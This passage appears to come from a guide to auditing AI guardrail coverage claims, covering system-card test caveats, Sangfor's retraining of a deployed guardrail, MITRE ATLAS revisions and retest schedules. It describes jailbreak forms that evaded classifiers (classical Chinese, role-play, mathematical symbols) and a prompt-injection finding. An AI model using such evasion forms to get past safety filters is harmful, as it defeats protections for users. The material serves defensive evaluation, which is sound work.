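A score may also depend on instructions that some customers don't have. Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. Anthropic attributes the difference to safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt. A company that builds its own chatbot on the model should use the scores measured without that prompt, or rerun the tests with its own.

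The comparison is also harder because some tests, such as OpenAI's content tests for GPT-6 Astra, leave out separate guardrails. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes four categories of classifier and gives examples of the uses each one includes. The examples clarify what each category means, which a short label often doesn't. But they can't replace a detection rate, because they show what Anthropic intends the classifiers to block, not how often they block it.

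#### Laboratories' warnings about fixed tests

In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis quote, Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Anthropic also reports that early versions of the model, trained to recognise instructions hidden in the results of tools such as web searches, became more likely to follow malicious instructions in text the user had pasted into the conversation. Both attacks are forms of prompt injection, so an average for that category could have stayed the same while protection against one of them weakened.

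Google warns in its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon that models quickly reach near-perfect scores on fixed benchmarks. It rewards its automated red-teaming system for finding new ways to manipulate the model, because new wordings of old attacks add little. Damianakis and Psounis point out that Google hasn't published its list of techniques or how many of them the system covered. Readers therefore can't check how much variety the system found.

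When OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an automated attacker, against a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow group of strategies. OpenAI now requires GPT-Red to use more than one style of attack. The requirement is sensible, but readers would need results for each type of attack to know whether it worked.

### Questions to ask about any coverage claim

A buyer or auditor can use these questions for a product map, an evaluation result or a system card:

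| Question | A useful answer includes |
|---|---|
| What does "covered" mean here? | Whether the control logs, alerts, blocks or only tests for the attack, and the minimum rate it must reach |
| What is the percentage a percentage of? | The full list, its release date and every entry left out |
| Which system did you test? | The product version, system prompt, settings and active safeguards |
| Did you change the control after seeing the attacks? | The results before and after the changes, plus a test on new attacks |
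| Who chose the attacks? | Their sources, and any overlap with the training data |
| How hard did the attackers try? | The number of attempts, the hours spent and whether they could adapt |
| What happened to harmless inputs? | The false-positive rate from the same run, at the same settings |
| Which results were worst? | Separate rates for each category and type of attack, including any that fell since the last version |
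| Which results did you leave out? | A list of all the tests run, with reasons for any unpublished results |

Some publishers will refuse to share the attacks, often for good reason, but they can answer nearly all of these questions without doing so. If a publisher won't answer, the auditor should write "not disclosed" in the cell and ask to test the control on a small set of new prompts. Even 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones would be enough to expose a control that misses half of all attacks.

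## Keeping the map accurate after deployment

Each result on a map describes one version of a control, tested on particular inputs and filed under one version of a taxonomy. If any of these changes, a correct mark can become wrong. The company with the fraud filter might raise the filter's threshold after complaints about false alarms, so it catches less than the map shows. Fraudsters might start using a scam that the tests don't cover. Or the taxonomy's maintainers might split the fraud category in two, leaving one old mark for two new rows.

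### Six threats to a deployed guardrail

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a guardrail in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. The guardrail is a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that labels a request or a single exchange as harmful or harmless. Sangfor trained the first version, v0, on about 200,000 examples and deployed it on 30 March 2026. From April to June, the company monitored live traffic and found 15 kinds of threat that the guardrail handled badly. The study describes six, each of which led to a new version.

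Three of the six put familiar harms into unfamiliar forms: classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical symbols. The other three looked like ordinary text but concerned subjects missing from the training data. These were false claims about which country a territory belongs to, misinformation that could lead to physical harm, and help with gambling. The figures are F1 scores out of 100:

| Version | Threat added | Score of previous version | Score of this version | Score of v6 |
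|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| v2 | Territorial claims | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| v3 | Physical-harm misinformation | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| v4 | Gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| v5 | Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| v6 | Mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each update fixed the row for the threat it added but helped much less with threats that Sangfor had not yet added. On mathematical symbols, for example, the first five updates raised the score only from 58.0 to 68.7, and the sixth raised it to 97.0. A seventh kind of threat could therefore easily get past v6.

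F1 scores don't show whether a guardrail is missing harmful requests or flagging harmless ones. On gambling, v0 caught only 43% of the harmful requests. On role-play, it caught 97% but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones, so the problem there was mostly false alarms. In v5, the guardrail still caught 98% of the harmful requests and flagged only 1.7% of the harmless ones.

#### How Sangfor trained each version

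Sangfor's security team first confirmed the problem and collected a description of it with at least 30 examples. Language models used these to write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For an unfamiliar form, they rewrote both harmful and harmless requests in that form, so that the guardrail would not learn to treat the form itself as harmful. For a new subject, they wrote harmless examples on the same subject, such as text that discourages gambling.

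The system then ran the current guardrail eight times on each example. It kept every example that the guardrail got wrong at least once or was unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones. Each new version started again from the base model and trained on all the examples kept so far, which helped preserve what earlier versions had learned.

Sangfor released a version only if it scored at least 95 on the new threat and lost no more than five points on any earlier one. If a version fell short, the system trained it further or generated new data, and after two failures people took over. Updates for 14 of the 15 threats passed, all except one for an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

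The release rule compares each version only with the one before it, so a score could fall by five points in every round. The largest fall on any threat that Sangfor had already added was 1.4 points, for classical Chinese between v1 and v4. Scores on some other tests fell further. When Sangfor added gambling, the score on a public moderation dataset fell from 77.8 to 73.8, although it was back to 76.8 by v6. A safer rule would also set a fixed minimum for each category and compare the new version with the best earlier one.

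#### What the operator's own study can show

The study is good evidence that retraining fixed the failures Sangfor had found. The test sets came mostly from real traffic and excluded the examples that started each round of training. The guardrail also improved on attacks reproduced from other researchers' papers. Between v0 and v6, its score rose from 75 to 94 on a set of classical Chinese attacks and from 71 to 92 on a set that used logical expressions.

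But Sangfor chose threats that its guardrail had handled badly, so the low starting scores don't represent the guardrail's performance on all traffic. The release rule also partly explains the high final scores. The study reports the same score that cleared v1 for release, so that test set was part of the development process.

Comparisons with other companies' guardrails favour Sangfor, because only Sangfor's guardrail was trained on these six threats. Llama Guard 3 scored below 1 on territorial claims, but that category reflects content rules where Sangfor operates, and Meta may not have intended its guardrail to enforce them.

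The study also can't show whether less harmful material reached users overall. That would require an estimate of everything the guardrail missed and, ideally, a comparison group of customers who stayed on v0. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, which sells the guardrail, but the team has released the test sets, so others can check the scores.

### Fixes that cover only the reported examples

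After the colleague's test of the fraud filter, the team might add the 12 missed requests to the training data, retest those 12, and find that the filter blocks them all. The row on the map would turn green, but the filter may have learned little beyond those 12 requests.

A reserved set of unseen variants can reveal this. Before the fix, someone who isn't working on the filter writes new variants of the missed requests, along with harmless requests in the same style, and keeps them from the developers. The results might look like this:

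| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reported requests caught | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Reserved variants caught | 20 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Reserved harmless requests wrongly flagged | 1 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

The fix has barely improved the filter's reach, and it has created false alarms, as the 24 added attacks did for Akhi's classifier.

Sangfor's experiments suggest that training only on a guardrail's mistakes is also risky. When Ming and colleagues left out the easy gambling examples, the retrained guardrail caught 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless ones. When they included a sample of easy examples, it caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. The size of the training set doesn't fully explain the difference, because a guardrail trained on a slightly larger set with a different balance of easy examples still wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless requests.

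A reserved set gradually becomes less useful as developers respond to its results, so the team should log every use, tell developers the scores but not the texts, and replace the set regularly. The team can keep retired items to check that later versions haven't gotten worse.

### When the taxonomy changes

ATLAS had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques when it launched in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021). By September 2025, MITRE counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, gives 84 and 56 for the November release, and the CyberDefenders glossary counted roughly 101 techniques by May 2026.

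Much of the recent growth concerns AI agents. MITRE (2026) studied four cases involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act across its user's systems without continuous supervision, and identified seven new techniques. Cunningham and Dotter describe the wider project, which contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

Suppose a company covers 55 of the 66 techniques in one release, or 83%. If the next release adds 20 techniques and the company covers none of them, its figure falls to 55 of 86, or 64%, even though its controls haven't changed. Attackers may have used some of the new techniques before MITRE listed them, in which case the 83% already left them out. The clearest way to report the change is "55 of the original 66, with 20 new techniques not yet assessed".

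New releases can also rename or split existing entries. In September 2025, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a program that matched rows by name would have reported one technique as missing and another as new. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic, so maps organised by tactic needed new labels even where the detection rules hadn't changed.

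Software can find many of these changes. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes a free editor that compares a map with a newer ATT&CK release and flags each entry whose identifier, name, description or mitigations have changed. When MITRE replaces a technique, its data link the old technique to the new one. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* uses these links to convert old labels.

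*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) generates its ATLAS rules from a saved copy of the catalogue and rebuilds them when MITRE publishes a new version. This avoids many manual editing errors, but rebuilding the map adds no new test results. Someone still has to read the changed descriptions and decide whether the old tests fit them.

A version number alone can be ambiguous, because MITRE has numbered ATLAS's website and data separately. The September 2025 update was version 4.6.0 of the website and 5.0.0 of the data. Gray Swan labels its map "v4.1", with 14 tactics and 66 techniques, but MITRE's September 2025 data had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, so readers can't be sure which list Gray Swan used. Giving the data version and date, and saving a copy of the list, would prevent this confusion.

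### When to retest

A yearly retest is too infrequent for a guardrail that can change several times in three months. The team should decide in advance which events require new tests:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The team retrains the control or changes its threshold, underlying model or system prompt | Retest every category, including harmless requests |
| A customer, red team or reviewer confirms a miss | Test reserved variants of it before and after the fix |
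| Researchers publish a new form of attack | Try the form in every category where an attacker could use it |
| The product gains a language, file type, tool or new group of customers | Test the affected categories with the new kind of input |
| The taxonomy has a new release | Review changed entries and mark new ones "not assessed" |
| None of these happens for three months | Test a small set of new prompts in each category |

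Three months is a suggestion, and the most severe categories may need a shorter interval. If an outside company supplies the control, the contract should require that company to announce changes, because the customer may otherwise have no way to know a retest is due.

### Looking for misses in unflagged traffic

Reviewers who read only what a control flags can find false alarms but not misses. To find misses, they also have to read some of the traffic the control let through, while protecting users' privacy.

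Suppose the fraud filter receives 100,000 messages in a month and flags 3,400, of which 400 are harmful. Reviewers then read a random 1,000 of the other 96,600 messages and find four harmful ones. At that rate, the filter missed about 390 harmful messages, so its recall was about 51%. Because four is a small number, the true recall could plausibly be from 29% to 73%. Even the top of that range is below the 82% the team calculated from its tests, so either the traffic differs from what the team assumed or the filter has become worse.

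Random sampling is expensive when harmful messages are rare, so Sangfor also searches for unusual traffic. Its system converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares it with the ten most similar training examples:

novelty = the average of (1 − similarity) over the ten nearest training examples

The system keeps conversations whose novelty scores are above the 99th percentile of the training examples' scores, and groups similar ones together. Once a group reaches 30 conversations, people decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. The system recalculates the threshold for each new version of the guardrail, so that subjects the guardrail has learned no longer count as new.

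This search can miss an attack that is tried only a few times or closely resembles harmless training examples. AdaptiveGuard, another system in the study, retrains itself when its detector finds unusual inputs. The detector never flagged the territorial claims or the physical-harm misinformation, because the text looked ordinary. Ming and colleagues report that such gaps are discovered mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling.

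A team should therefore divide its reviewers' time between random messages, unusual messages and customer reports. Reviewers should not check only borderline scores, because the attacks that Biswas's detectors missed had scores close to zero. The team should calculate the miss rate from the random sample alone, since the other messages reached reviewers because they looked suspicious.

### A record for each category

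A coloured cell has no room for all this information, so each cell should link to a record. For the fraud category, the record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category and taxonomy | Help with fraud, company risk list 2.1 (1 November 2026) |
| Control | Input filter 3.2, threshold 0.7, reads single messages |
| Date tested | 20 November 2026 |
| Test sources | Past incidents, paraphrases by two writers, and two attack types kept out of training |
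| Recall on known forms | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| Recall on paraphrases | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Recall on unseen types | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Adaptive attackers | Not tested |
| False-positive rate | 30 of 1,000 ordinary customer questions (3%) |
| Unflagged traffic | 4 harmful messages in a random sample of 1,000 |
| Known misses | Requests spread over several messages |
| Not tested | Spanish, images |
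| Owner and next test | Fraud team, by 20 February 2027, or sooner after any change |

Each recall figure should also be listed with its interval. Known misses should stay in the record after they are fixed, along with the date of the fix and the result on reserved variants, so a later team can check whether the problem has returned.

New results should be entered alongside the old ones, because a fall from 70% to 55% is easy to overlook if the 70% has been deleted. The map can also compare the control version in each record with the version now in use. If they differ, the cell should change automatically from "covered" to "retest due".
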